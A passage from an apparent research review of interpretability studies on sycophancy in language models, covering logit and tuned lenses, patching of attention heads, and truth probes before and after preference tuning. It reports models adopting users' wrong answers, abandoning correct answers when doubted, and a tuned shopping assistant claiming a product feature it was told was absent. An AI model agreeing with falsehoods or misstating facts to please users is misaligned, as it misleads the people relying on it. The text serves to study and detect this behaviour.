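The researchers steered the activations towards different probabilities and checked whether later layers contained the predictions those probabilities implied. In the Qwen and Llama models, they usually did when the researchers edited layers after roughly the first third of the network. When the researchers edited earlier layers, the new predictions disappeared in later layers and the original ones returned. If a researcher removed the representation of Canberra from an early layer, later layers might likewise recover it from the words "capital" and "Australia", and the researcher could wrongly conclude from the unchanged answer that the model had never used it. Reading the later layers after the edit would show whether the change had lasted.

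Edits in the last third of the layers had the largest effect on the models' predictions. The predictions moved towards those implied by the new probabilities, and were often nearly as accurate as the unedited model's. Inserting random probabilities didn't have this effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The models also formed these states from the letters they had read, which gives some evidence about their causes as well as their effects.

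An edit close to the output can change the next word without changing anything like a belief. The probabilities of the hidden states determine the probabilities of the next letter, so an edit that changes the first can also change the second. Balcells and colleagues tried to separate the two with edits that left the next letter's probabilities unchanged. Suppose two hidden states are equally likely to produce an F next, but only one of them tends to lead to a Q after that. Shifting probability between these states shouldn't affect the next letter, but it should affect the one after it.

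The researchers could still read the effects of such edits in later layers, but they did not establish whether the edits changed predictions beyond the next letter. The same approach could provide a strong test for Canberra. A researcher would look for an edit that does not change the model's next word but does change the driving time it calculates several sentences later.

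## Whether the correct answer is computed inside the model and then replaced

A model that agrees with the user about Sydney could arrive at that answer in two ways. In *replacement*, the middle layers rank Canberra first, and later layers move Sydney above it. In *redirection*, the user's remark takes effect before either city is ahead, so Sydney is the first answer to lead. Replacement would suggest a changed report, because the model would have reached the right answer before giving another one. Redirection is consistent with either a changed report or a belief adopted for the conversation.

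### Reading an answer before the last layer

Researchers usually track the answer from layer to layer with the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post. A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. The lens applies the same step earlier:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the state at the last token after some layer.
2. Rescale that state with the model's final normalisation, as the model itself does before its output step.
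3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, often for the candidate answers alone.

In short,

scores at a layer = output matrix × normalised state after that layer

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the result is the same as if the researcher had switched off all the later layers.

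Unlike a truth probe, the lens needs no training. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that the lens is also a stricter test. A probe can find the right answer along a direction that the model never uses, but the lens finds it only along directions that the model's output step uses.

This is also the lens's blind spot, because a state can contain information that will decide the answer but isn't yet in output form. Suppose an invented model keeps three numbers at the last token. The output step uses the first as Canberra's score and the second as Sydney's. It ignores the third, which records that the user named the second city. (The example leaves out the normalisation.)

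| After layer | State under replacement | Lens gives Canberra | State under redirection | Lens gives Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0, 0, 0) | 50% | (0, 0, 0) | 50% |
| 12 | (2, 0, 0) | 88% | (0, 0, 1) | 50% |
| 17 | (2, 5, 0) | 5% | (0, 3, 1) | 5% |

The lens shows the replacement, because Canberra clearly leads after layer 12. Under redirection, the lens shows no effect at that layer, although the third number is already present for a later layer to use. A researcher who used only the lens would conclude that the remark had no effect until layer 17.

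### Copying false examples

The early evidence for replacement came from prompts with wrongly labelled examples, not from users' opinions. Halawi and colleagues gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a task, such as judging whether a review is positive, followed by a new case to label. In the false version, they changed the labels consistently, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. They tested eight base models and instruction-tuned versions of three of them on 14 datasets.

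In the early layers, accuracy measured with the lens was similar after true and false examples. Later, it kept rising after true examples but fell after false ones, and this split began at about the same layer in a given model across datasets. The researchers call this drop "overthinking", because stopping the model partway gives better accuracy than running all its layers. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, corrected for its general bias towards particular labels.

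| Examples in the prompt | GPT-J stopped after layer 16 | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| True | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| False | 47.7% | 37.4% |

The 10-point fall in the second row means that in at least a tenth of cases the right label was ahead after layer 16 and behind by the end. But replacement after layer 16 explains only part of the lost accuracy. False examples lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 28 points, and 16 of those were already lost at layer 16, so in many cases the right label probably never got ahead. Stopping early helped the other two models in the comparison much less, by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX. Overthinking also occurred in the instruction-tuned models, so it isn't limited to base models.

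The researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads in the later layers that attend to earlier examples of the same kind and copy their labels. Disabling five of these heads in GPT-J closed 39% of the gap between true and false examples on average. Disabling five random heads barely reduced the gap.

A model that copies false labels may not be contradicting what it believes. Forty examples that label praise "negative" could teach it that the labels are reversed, which would make "negative" the correct answer for praise. On one dataset, Halawi and colleagues replaced the two labels with "A" and "B", which have no ordinary connection with praise or criticism. With false examples, the middle layers then did no better than chance. The middle layers' earlier success had therefore depended on the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative", but this doesn't make the final answer insincere.

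### A user's wrong opinion

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to users' opinions. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and had the user name a randomly chosen wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Four of the seven were tuned assistants (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE), while OPT, Pythia and Falcon were base models, so the average doesn't describe either kind. The average also includes questions a model would have got wrong without the remark, and agreement on those isn't sycophancy in the sense used here. When the user claimed to be a beginner, agreement ranged from 51% to 91% among the base models and from 43% to 78% among the assistants. Evidently a model doesn't need preference tuning to repeat a user's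 wrong answer, though a base model may only be continuing the text.

The user's claimed expertise had little effect on how often the models agreed with them. The researchers had users introduce themselves as beginners, as moderately experienced or as experts, such as professors of the subject. Agreement varied by less than five points in six of the models and by about seven in Pythia. Those six agreed slightly more often with beginners than with the others, but if they were treating the user's opinion as evidence, they should have agreed most often with experts.

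Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent expertise, because the states for the three kinds of user nearly coincided at a late layer. But they compared only the main directions of variation at that layer, so the models may represent expertise along other directions or at other layers. The newer assistants that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to how reliable a source was.

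To follow the preference through the layers, Wang and colleagues took the logit-lens scores of the four options and calculated

decision score = (option's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose the scores at some layer are 5 for Sydney, 3 for Canberra, 2 for Perth and 1 for Melbourne. Canberra's decision score is (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5, and Sydney's is 1. The measure shows the order and relative spacing of the options but not how strong the preference is. Scores of 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would give the same results, even though the options would be nearly tied.

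The researchers examined the internal layers of two of the assistants. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the right answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in the first ten layers, with or without the remark. At around layers 16 to 19, the model moved towards the right answer if there was no remark and towards the user's answer if there was one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shift came at about layer 22.

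Wang and colleagues observe that, once the user had stated an opinion, Llama never established a strong preference for the right answer. They describe the effect as the user's opinion overriding what the model has learned, but redirection is a better description because there was no strong preference to override.

Their patching experiment doesn't settle whether the model computes the correct answer and then replaces it. When they copied a state from the neutral prompt into the run with the opinion, Llama's agreement fell by 36%, and the reverse copy raised agreement to 47%. They made these copies at layer 32, Llama's last layer. The answer is nearly fixed by then, so the experiment comes close to copying the answer itself. It confirms that the late state determines the output but can't show where the opinion took effect.

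### Where the opinion enters

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for effects that the lens misses. They tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, on four-option questions about science, medicine and engineering. They ended every prompt with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token would be a letter.

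Each question came in three versions. The plain version contained no opinion, and in the opinion version the user named a wrong option. The label-swapped version also contained no opinion, but the researchers swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one. Suppose the right answer is helium and its letter changes from D to B. A model that follows the content should change its answer from D to B, which is correct. In the opinion version, the model also changes from D to B, but this is a mistake because B is still hydrogen.

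The swap controls for the ordinary process of choosing a letter, which the researchers call answer retrieval. Any late layer that helps produce the letter will look important in the opinion version, even if it has nothing to do with opinions. If the opinion mattered only during retrieval, the same layers should matter in both altered versions.

The researchers also used the swaps to check whether the model knew the answers, and excluded any question on which it did not choose the right answer after that answer moved to a new letter. On 32.8% of the questions Llama passed, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer, and the researchers used those questions for the main experiment.

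They then patched the state at the last token from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the plain answer:

recovery = (lead after patching − lead before patching) ÷ (lead in the plain run − lead before patching)

The "lead" is the score of the plain answer minus the score of the changed one. Suppose Canberra leads Sydney by 4 in the plain run and trails by 2 after the user's remark. If a patch puts Canberra ahead by 1, the recovery is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.5.

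Patching the last token at an early layer should have no effect if information from the remark hasn't reached that token yet, because later layers can still read it from the remark's own position. Once the information has arrived, the patch overwrites it, and the right answer should begin to return.

In Llama, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on, so retrieval begins at layer 17. The logit lens gave the same result, with all four options near 25% until layer 16. In the opinion run, patching began to restore the right answer at around layer 12, so the user's opinion had reached the last token several layers before the lens showed any answer ahead. When retrieval began, the user's option rose sharply and the right one did not. The opinion therefore redirected retrieval, and the lens does not show the early part of that redirection.

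A small set of early attention heads carries the opinion. When the researchers replaced the outputs of four of these heads in Llama with their outputs from the plain run, wrong agreement fell from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, it took ten heads to reduce it to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Silencing a single head in Llama raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44% and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6%.

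The heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, which later heads use to retrieve the answer. They don't simply copy a letter or a word. In Llama, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and again when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The researchers tested the pointer explanation by moving a head's output into an unrelated question. Output from an opinion head raised the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as output from a retrieval head did.

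A model can have a pointer to the city that the user favours without believing that the city is the capital. But a model that came to accept the user's claim would also have to register the claim first, so the pointer is consistent both with the model changing only what it reports and with the model adopting the belief for the conversation.

Nor does redirection show that the model lost the right answer. The patching and the lens covered only the last token. A remark that comes after the question leaves the vectors over the question and its options unchanged, so whatever marks Canberra as the right option may still be there, unused. (The next section covers the claim that models register the user's error and agree anyway.)

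Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found both kinds of head. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in the base and tuned models. The tuned model's ten strongest had more than twice the effect of the same heads in the base model, while the retrieval heads had almost identical effects in both. Tuning seems to have amplified an existing response to stated opinions and barely changed retrieval, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

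### Doubt without an alternative

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model no other answer to retrieve. Chen and colleagues had the user ask this after Llama answered correctly, then patched the heads again. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same as when the user proposed a different answer. Mistral also used a largely different set of heads. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of the questions, too few to analyse.

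Several of the attention heads that mattered only for doubt strongly encoded the original, correct answer after the user had spoken. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. This would be a form of replacement, since the model had already produced the correct answer before the user expressed doubt.

Neither method directly shows the heads suppressing the original answer, though. Patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, and probes show that they carry the original answer, but that the heads lower that answer's score is an inference. The original answer is also already written in the conversation, so the heads may be getting it from the text and not from anything the model represents as true. Expressing doubt after wrong answers too would be a useful control. If the same heads encoded and suppressed those answers, they would be responding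 to whatever the model had just said.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of doubt in two smaller models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. It also found a small group of influential heads, mostly in the middle layers, which attended strongly to the user's words of doubt. Steering these heads reduced the share of correct answers the models abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama.

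Genadi and colleagues compared their steering direction with "truthful" directions from earlier research and found little overlap. If those directions track what a model represents as true, backing down when its answer is doubted is largely separate from judging the facts. That would suggest the model changes what it reports rather than what it believes. But Schouten and colleagues found that truth directions also shift with the surrounding text, so a direction from one setting may miss a change of belief in another.

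### How the preference moves during written reasoning

Chen and colleagues made the models answer at once. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, instead followed the preference while models reasoned in writing. They used a variant of the logit lens called the tuned lens, because middle layers may store an answer in a different format from the last layer. For each layer, the researchers trained a small translator, consisting of a matrix and an offset:

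scores at a layer = output matrix × (translator matrix × state + offset)

Each translator in the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the model's final predictions on ordinary text. The tuned lens therefore misses less than the logit lens, but it is also more like a probe, because it may use signs of what later layers will do to predict an answer before they compute it.

The researchers looked inside three tuned assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. In one version of the prompt, the user suggested an answer and added "but I'm curious what you think". In another, the suggestion came from a Stanford professor. The researchers divided each piece of written reasoning into ten equal parts. After each part, they made the model complete the sentence "Therefore, the best answer is (" and calculated

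preference = score of the model's original answer − score of the suggested answer

The original answer is the one the model gives when nobody suggests an answer. It may be wrong, and some questions were moral dilemmas with no right answer. A positive result means the model still leans towards its original answer. The researchers sorted the cases by whether the model adopted the suggestion when answering directly and whether it did so when reasoning first.

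| Direct answer | Answer after reasoning | Preference during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested | Suggested | Moved further towards the suggestion |
| Suggested | Original | Moved from the suggestion to the original |
| Original | Suggested | Moved from the original to the suggestion |
| Original | Original | Stayed with the original |

The end points were inevitable because the researchers had sorted the cases by their final answers. But in the first three groups, the preference kept moving in one direction as the reasoning went on, so the model's initial leaning didn't determine the outcome.

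The third group comes closest to replacement, since the model starts out favouring its original answer and ends with the user's. But the change happens as the model writes out its argument, not between layers. The curve could look the same whether the argument led the model to the user's answer or only justified a tendency to agree with the user.

The reasoning text helps to separate these possibilities. On factual questions, the most common flaw in reasoning that ended in agreement was inconsistency, where the text supported a different answer, or none, and the model then chose the suggestion anyway. In a case that the researchers classed as a calculation error, Qwen calculated a value of 2, which wasn't among the options, and then chose the user's 12.5. Persuasion is a poor explanation for these answers because they don't follow from the reasoning before them. When reasoning led a model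 away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion, so a reader couldn't have seen the preference change.

Models usually agreed with the user less often when they reasoned before answering. On questions it had first answered correctly, Qwen adopted the user's wrong suggestion 38.3% of the time when it answered directly and 8.2% when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose internals Feng and colleagues could not examine, the rate rose from 8.1% to 17.2% with reasoning.

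The professor had much more influence than the user, raising Qwen's direct agreement to 83.9%. But Wang and colleagues had found that the same model agreed less often with an expert described in the third person than with a user who claimed to be one. The wording may explain the difference, because "I'm curious what you think" invites the model to disagree.

Feng and colleagues also applied the tuned lens just before the first word of the answer. Neither answer was clearly ahead in the early layers. From the middle layers on, the model began to lean one way, which was towards the suggested answer when it had been given a suggestion and did no reasoning. The researchers report no early lead for the original answer that later layers removed, even with a lens that can read more formats. Telling the model to think step by step weakened the lean towards the suggestion before the model had written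 anything.

### Whether an early preference is a belief

The best evidence that a model computes the correct answer and then replaces it within a single pass through its layers comes from prompts filled with false examples, and even there mainly from GPT-J. A user's stated opinion changes what the model retrieves, while doubt without suggesting another answer probably suppresses an answer the model has already given. In the Sydney case the user names a city, so the model probably doesn't compute Canberra first and then replace it with Sydney.

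Even a clear early lead for Canberra would be weak evidence of belief. A person who hears "the capital of Australia" may think of Sydney first and then correct themselves, and nobody would say they believed it was Sydney. Similarly, Canberra might lead in a middle layer only because the word often appears near "Australia", before later layers use the rest of the prompt.

The early preference also does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. After false examples, GPT-J's preference at layer 16 was right less than half the time. When later layers replace the early preference, the model doesn't use it for that answer, and none of these studies tested whether the model uses it for anything else. A representationalist could say the belief is whatever in the weights leads the model to favour Canberra across many prompts, including prompts about flights and parliament. An early lead for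 Canberra would then be a sign of the belief, but so would a correct answer to a neutral question.

The opinion heads allow a stronger test. A tester could have the user suggest that Sydney is Australia's capital, then ask the model for the driving time from Melbourne to parliament, once with the heads active and once with them disabled. If the answer fitted Sydney with the heads active and Canberra with them disabled, the user's remark would be affecting the model's reasoning through the same heads that change its answer about the capital. This result would be expected whether the model had formed a belief for the conversation or was pretending consistently. If the driving time fitted Canberra both times, but the model named Sydney as the capital only with the heads active, the heads would be changing its report but not its reasoning.

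## The same model before and after preference training

Researchers can compare what a model says with its internal state both before and after preference tuning. If only the later checkpoint agrees with a user's false claim about Sydney, but its activations still represent the claim as false, tuning probably changed what the model says but not what it believes.

### Keeping the old probe or fitting a new one

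Tuning changes a model's weights, so the direction that separated true from false statements before tuning may no longer do so. A researcher can fit a probe before tuning and apply it unchanged to the tuned model, or fit a new probe of the same kind to the tuned model's activations.

Suppose that before tuning, the invented two-number model gives (1, 0) for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and (−1, 0) for the same sentence with "Sydney" instead. The fixed probe classifies a sentence as true if its first number is above zero. Tuning could affect the two probes in several ways.

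| What tuning did | Canberra | Sydney | Fixed probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | Canberra true, Sydney false | Canberra true, Sydney false |
| Rotated the truth direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | No verdict, both score zero | Canberra true, Sydney false |
| Shifted every score upwards | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | Both true, Canberra higher | Canberra true, Sydney false |
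| Reversed this one belief | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | Canberra false, Sydney true | The same, if fitted on other facts |

If a probe fitted before tuning still works afterward, the old direction has survived. If it fails, the model may have lost the information or may only represent it along a different direction. A refitted probe can find information that has moved, but the researcher has to supply the correct labels again, and the new probe, like any probe, may find a direction that the model doesn't use. The researcher also has to leave the disputed fact out of the fitting. Otherwise the new probe might learn to label Canberra "true" even if the model's belief has reversed.

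Studies often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gets 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false", so the fixed probe in the third row has a perfect AUROC even though it labels the Sydney claim true.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extend this in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained models against particular concepts, such as agreement with the user, then tried to detect those concepts again at five levels: reusing the original probe, refitting it, refitting a nonlinear one, reading a different layer, or using a different model. Refitting a linear probe was enough in most settings, including after DPO.

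### How much more the tuned model agrees

Preference tuning can increase agreement even when the reward favours corrections on average. The simple calculation described earlier gave every agreeing reply the same reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues also cover rewards that vary from reply to reply. In that case,

tuned odds of agreeing = starting odds × (average of e^(reward/β) over agreeing replies ÷ the same average over correcting replies)

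where β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose every correcting reply earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies earn 0 and the tenth earns 4. Agreeing replies earn only 0.4 on average. With β at 4, a model that agreed 20% of the time drops to about 19%. With β at 1, the rare reply that earns 4 dominates the average, and agreement rises to 37%. (These figures are invented.)

The researchers took questions in which a user states a false belief, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then sampled several replies from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more replies made the chosen one more likely to agree on questions where agreeing replies had the higher average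 score, and less likely to agree on the rest. A version of the model tuned with reinforcement learning agreed with users more often than the supervised version did.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced the change through each stage of Olmo 3 7B's training. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, then had a user challenge the answer in 11 ways. The supervised checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO checkpoint 32% of the time. The rate stayed about the same through the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

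Both checkpoints answered these questions correctly before the challenge, so DPO hadn't erased the facts. It could have made the model more willing to change its report or more likely to treat a challenge as evidence. None of the 11 challenges proposed another answer, so the result applies more directly to questions like "Are you sure?" than to suggestions like "Sydney". When the researchers added challenges that named a wrong answer, the models changed their answers even more often.

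The preference data contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. Only 4% of it came from conversations with more than one turn, and when exactly one of two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred response only 10.6% of the time. The model's sycophancy seems to come from how developers made the pairs. In about half of them, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and no one compared the two responses. The larger model gives way to challenges 22.5 times as often, and DPO apparently passed on this tendency along with the larger model's higher quality. The student model gave way 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

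So preference tuning can teach a model to give in even when no rater has rewarded agreement. But in the official checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, another Allen Institute model, agreement fell slightly at the DPO stage, which used pairs drawn from a wide pool of models and judged by GPT. When the researchers retrained the supervised checkpoint on pairs made with the two Qwen models, its agreement rate more than doubled.

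### The truth direction on undisputed facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of models at different stages of training, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each family, it compares a base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the instruct model, which went through every post-training stage. Of the three Llama versions, only the instruct model had preference tuning.

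The supervised Llama comes from the Tülu 3 project, while Meta trained the instruct model separately with its own data, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Comparing the base and instruct models is still informative, because if a direction survives all of post-training, preference tuning is unlikely to have changed it much.

The researchers found truth directions by difference in means and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The truth directions of the base, supervised and instruct models were very similar. But the base model's direction associated with refusing harmful requests had little similarity to those of the later models, so the method can evidently detect a change.

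They then tested fixed and refitted probes. They fitted each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test statements | Supervised, refitted | Supervised, fixed | Instruct, refitted | Instruct, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish words | 98.5% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.0% | 93.1% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
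| Animal classes | 96.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Element symbols | 94.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.6% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The fixed probe did about as well as the refitted one everywhere, and often slightly better. Du and colleagues also used the base model's direction to steer the instruct model into flipping its labels between TRUE and FALSE, and it was about as effective as the instruct model's own direction.

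Patching between checkpoints gave a less symmetrical result. States copied from the base model into a tuned one nearly always produced the expected label, but states copied the other way often did not. The researchers conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

These results make it unlikely that preference tuning changed how Llama represents truth in general. They don't show what happens when a user disagrees, because the prompts contained only plain statements. The prompts also gave four labelled examples, and the researchers read the activations at the last token, so the direction may partly represent the label the model was about to write.

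### A shop assistant that has read the specification

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which, after RLHF, a gap opened between what a model had been told and what it said. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. The model acts as a shopping assistant for someone who wants a product with a particular feature. Its prompt states that the cheapest product has the feature, states that the product lacks it, or leaves this information out. The shopper can see only the price. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present.

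| What the prompt says about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers measured the link between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after preference training, largely because the model said yes in most cases, regardless of the prompt. Its claims still followed the facts to some extent, since it was least likely to promise a feature when it had been told the feature was absent.

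Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief by asking about the feature in a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of each answer. These answers stayed closer to the facts than the model's claims to the shopper did. They conclude that RLHF mostly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than making its beliefs less accurate.

Like answers to MASK's neutral questions, a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of belief, because RLHF may have changed what the model tells shoppers without changing how it answers in a format they never see. The prompt also states the fact, so a correct answer shows only that the model can still find it there. A better test would have the model use the fact without discussing it, for example by scheduling returns for customers who will send back any product that lacks the feature.

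Liang and colleagues took the models from their own earlier work and call the untuned ones "base" LLMs, which could mean pure text predictors or assistants that hadn't yet had this round of RLHF. Either way, the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF if it began from the exact checkpoint they tested. If other training came in between, that training may have caused some of the change. The RLHF also rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction, which encourages overselling more than a reward that counts what happens after the purchase as well.

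### Attention heads that respond to the user's mistake

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the boldest claim about matched models. Pandey argues that a sycophantic model detects the user's error with the same attention heads that it uses for any false statement. The study covers 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, plus an updated version of one of them.

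Pandey ranked every head by how differently it behaves in two kinds of prompt. For sycophancy, the user stated either a wrong or a right answer to a trivia question:

importance = length of (average output when the user is wrong − average output when the user is right)

The test for what Pandey calls "factual lying" compared plain false and true statements on different subjects. The name is misleading, because the model only has to judge what it reads, not lie.

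The two rankings overlapped heavily. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of its top 15 for one task were also in its top 15 for the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the 12 models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. The overlap seems to depend on the tasks having correct answers, since on Gemma it fell to 5 out of 15 when Pandey used a comparison task with no right or wrong answers. Seven models were also told to assert a falsehood, and the heads that mattered for this overlapped with the sycophancy heads too, though usually less.

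Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Agreement with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So the heads help keep the model from agreeing with users' errors, and the rise in agreement doesn't come from general damage to the model. Accuracy also held steady in Qwen3-8B, but at 50%, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false task, so that result is only weak evidence that silencing the heads did no general damage there.

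The unchanged accuracy is a problem for Pandey's interpretation. If the shared heads detect false statements, silencing them should make the model worse at recognising such statements. Other heads may take over when the model judges an isolated statement but not when it answers a user. Alternatively, the shared heads may pass on a judgement computed elsewhere in the model, in which case they would help the model correct users' errors rather than detect them.

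Pandey's comparisons between checkpoints test whether this machinery changes along with behaviour.

| Comparison | Further training | Agreement with errors | Internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B | New post-training of the same base | 39% → 3.5% | Shared heads: 57 → 51 of the top 72 |
| Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 3.6 times as high afterwards | Correlation between the two rankings: 0.846 → 0.848 |
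| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO against sycophancy | 28% → 2% | Probe transfer changed by less than 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | DPO against sycophancy | 52% → 28% | Probe transfer changed by less than 0.026 |

Meta gave the two models in the first pair different post-training from the same base, and preference tuning was only one part of each course, so the pair doesn't compare a model before and after preference tuning. Still, the newer model's agreement rate was less than a tenth of the older one's, while most of the shared heads stayed the same. Pandey also removed the sycophancy direction from both models' activations. This raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one, so the newer model's resistance seems to depend more on that direction.

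Pandey's comparison is cleaner because it used DPO on 1,000 preference pairs made to reduce sycophancy, along with control models trained on neutral pairs. Agreement fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma. To check the internal state, Pandey fitted a probe on the sycophancy prompts and measured its AUROC on plain true and false statements. The change in AUROC stayed within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

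Pandey measured transfer between tasks, whereas Du and colleagues measured transfer between checkpoints. If Pandey refitted the probe at each stage, DPO could have rotated the directions for both tasks together without changing the result. The result therefore shows that the two tasks remained linked, but it does not show that a truth direction stayed fixed. The link is also imperfect, with probe transfer of 0.83 to 0.85 in three of the models and only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

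The comparisons suggest that preference training changed what the models said rather than what they believed. Agreement rose in one pair and fell in the others, but the heads that respond to the user's error stayed largely the same. It is less certain that a model registers the error when it agrees with the user. Pandey averaged over all the prompts, however the model answered, and Gemma corrected the user most of the time, so the signal could come mainly from those conversations. Repeating the analysis on only the prompts where the model agreed with the user would test this.

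Pandey presents the result as extending earlier work in which late layers override a correct answer. That fits poorly with the finding that a stated opinion redirects retrieval before the right answer becomes the leading candidate, and with Pandey's own logit-lens readings. In those readings, the middle-layer signal that the study links to an override was large in Gemma-2-2B but absent in Llama-3.1-70B.

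But registering an error doesn't require an override, because a model could represent that the user's claim about Sydney is false without ever retrieving "Canberra" as the answer to give. The heads in the two accounts also have opposite effects, since silencing the opinion heads makes a model agree less and silencing Pandey's heads makes it agree more. A model may well have both kinds, with its reply depending on which has the stronger effect. Preference tuning could then change how often the model agrees by changing their relative strength, without changing what the model represents about Australia.

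### Sycophantic answers move away from other falsehoods

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report evidence that seems to point the other way. To collect sycophantic answers, they asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in the subject, and suggested an answer. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model abandoned its original choice for the user's.

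Researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts and logical inferences, and tested whether the probes could pick out sycophantic answers. In the base versions of Llama, the AUROC was 0.74. In the chat versions, it fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter model, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Qwen models gave similar results.

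The researchers also measured the angle between the two kinds of probe direction, using a version of cosine similarity that gives little weight to directions along which the activations hardly vary. This version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. On this measure, too, sycophantic answers were further from other falsehoods in the chat models than in the base models.

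Ying and colleagues compared directions within each model, so their results show that the directions for ordinary facts and sycophantic answers moved apart, but not which one moved. Using fixed probes, Du and colleagues found that the direction for ordinary facts barely moved in Llama-3.1-8B, so the direction for sycophantic answers probably moved in that model. This inference is somewhat uncertain because the two studies read activations at different positions and used different statements.

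The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict Pandey's. Pandey's probe reads activations before the reply and separates prompts in which *the user's claim* is wrong from those in which it is right. Ying and colleagues' probe reads the reply itself and tests whether *the model's own answer* looks false. A tuned model might represent "The capital is Sydney" as false when the user says it, but no longer do so when it repeats the claim in agreement.

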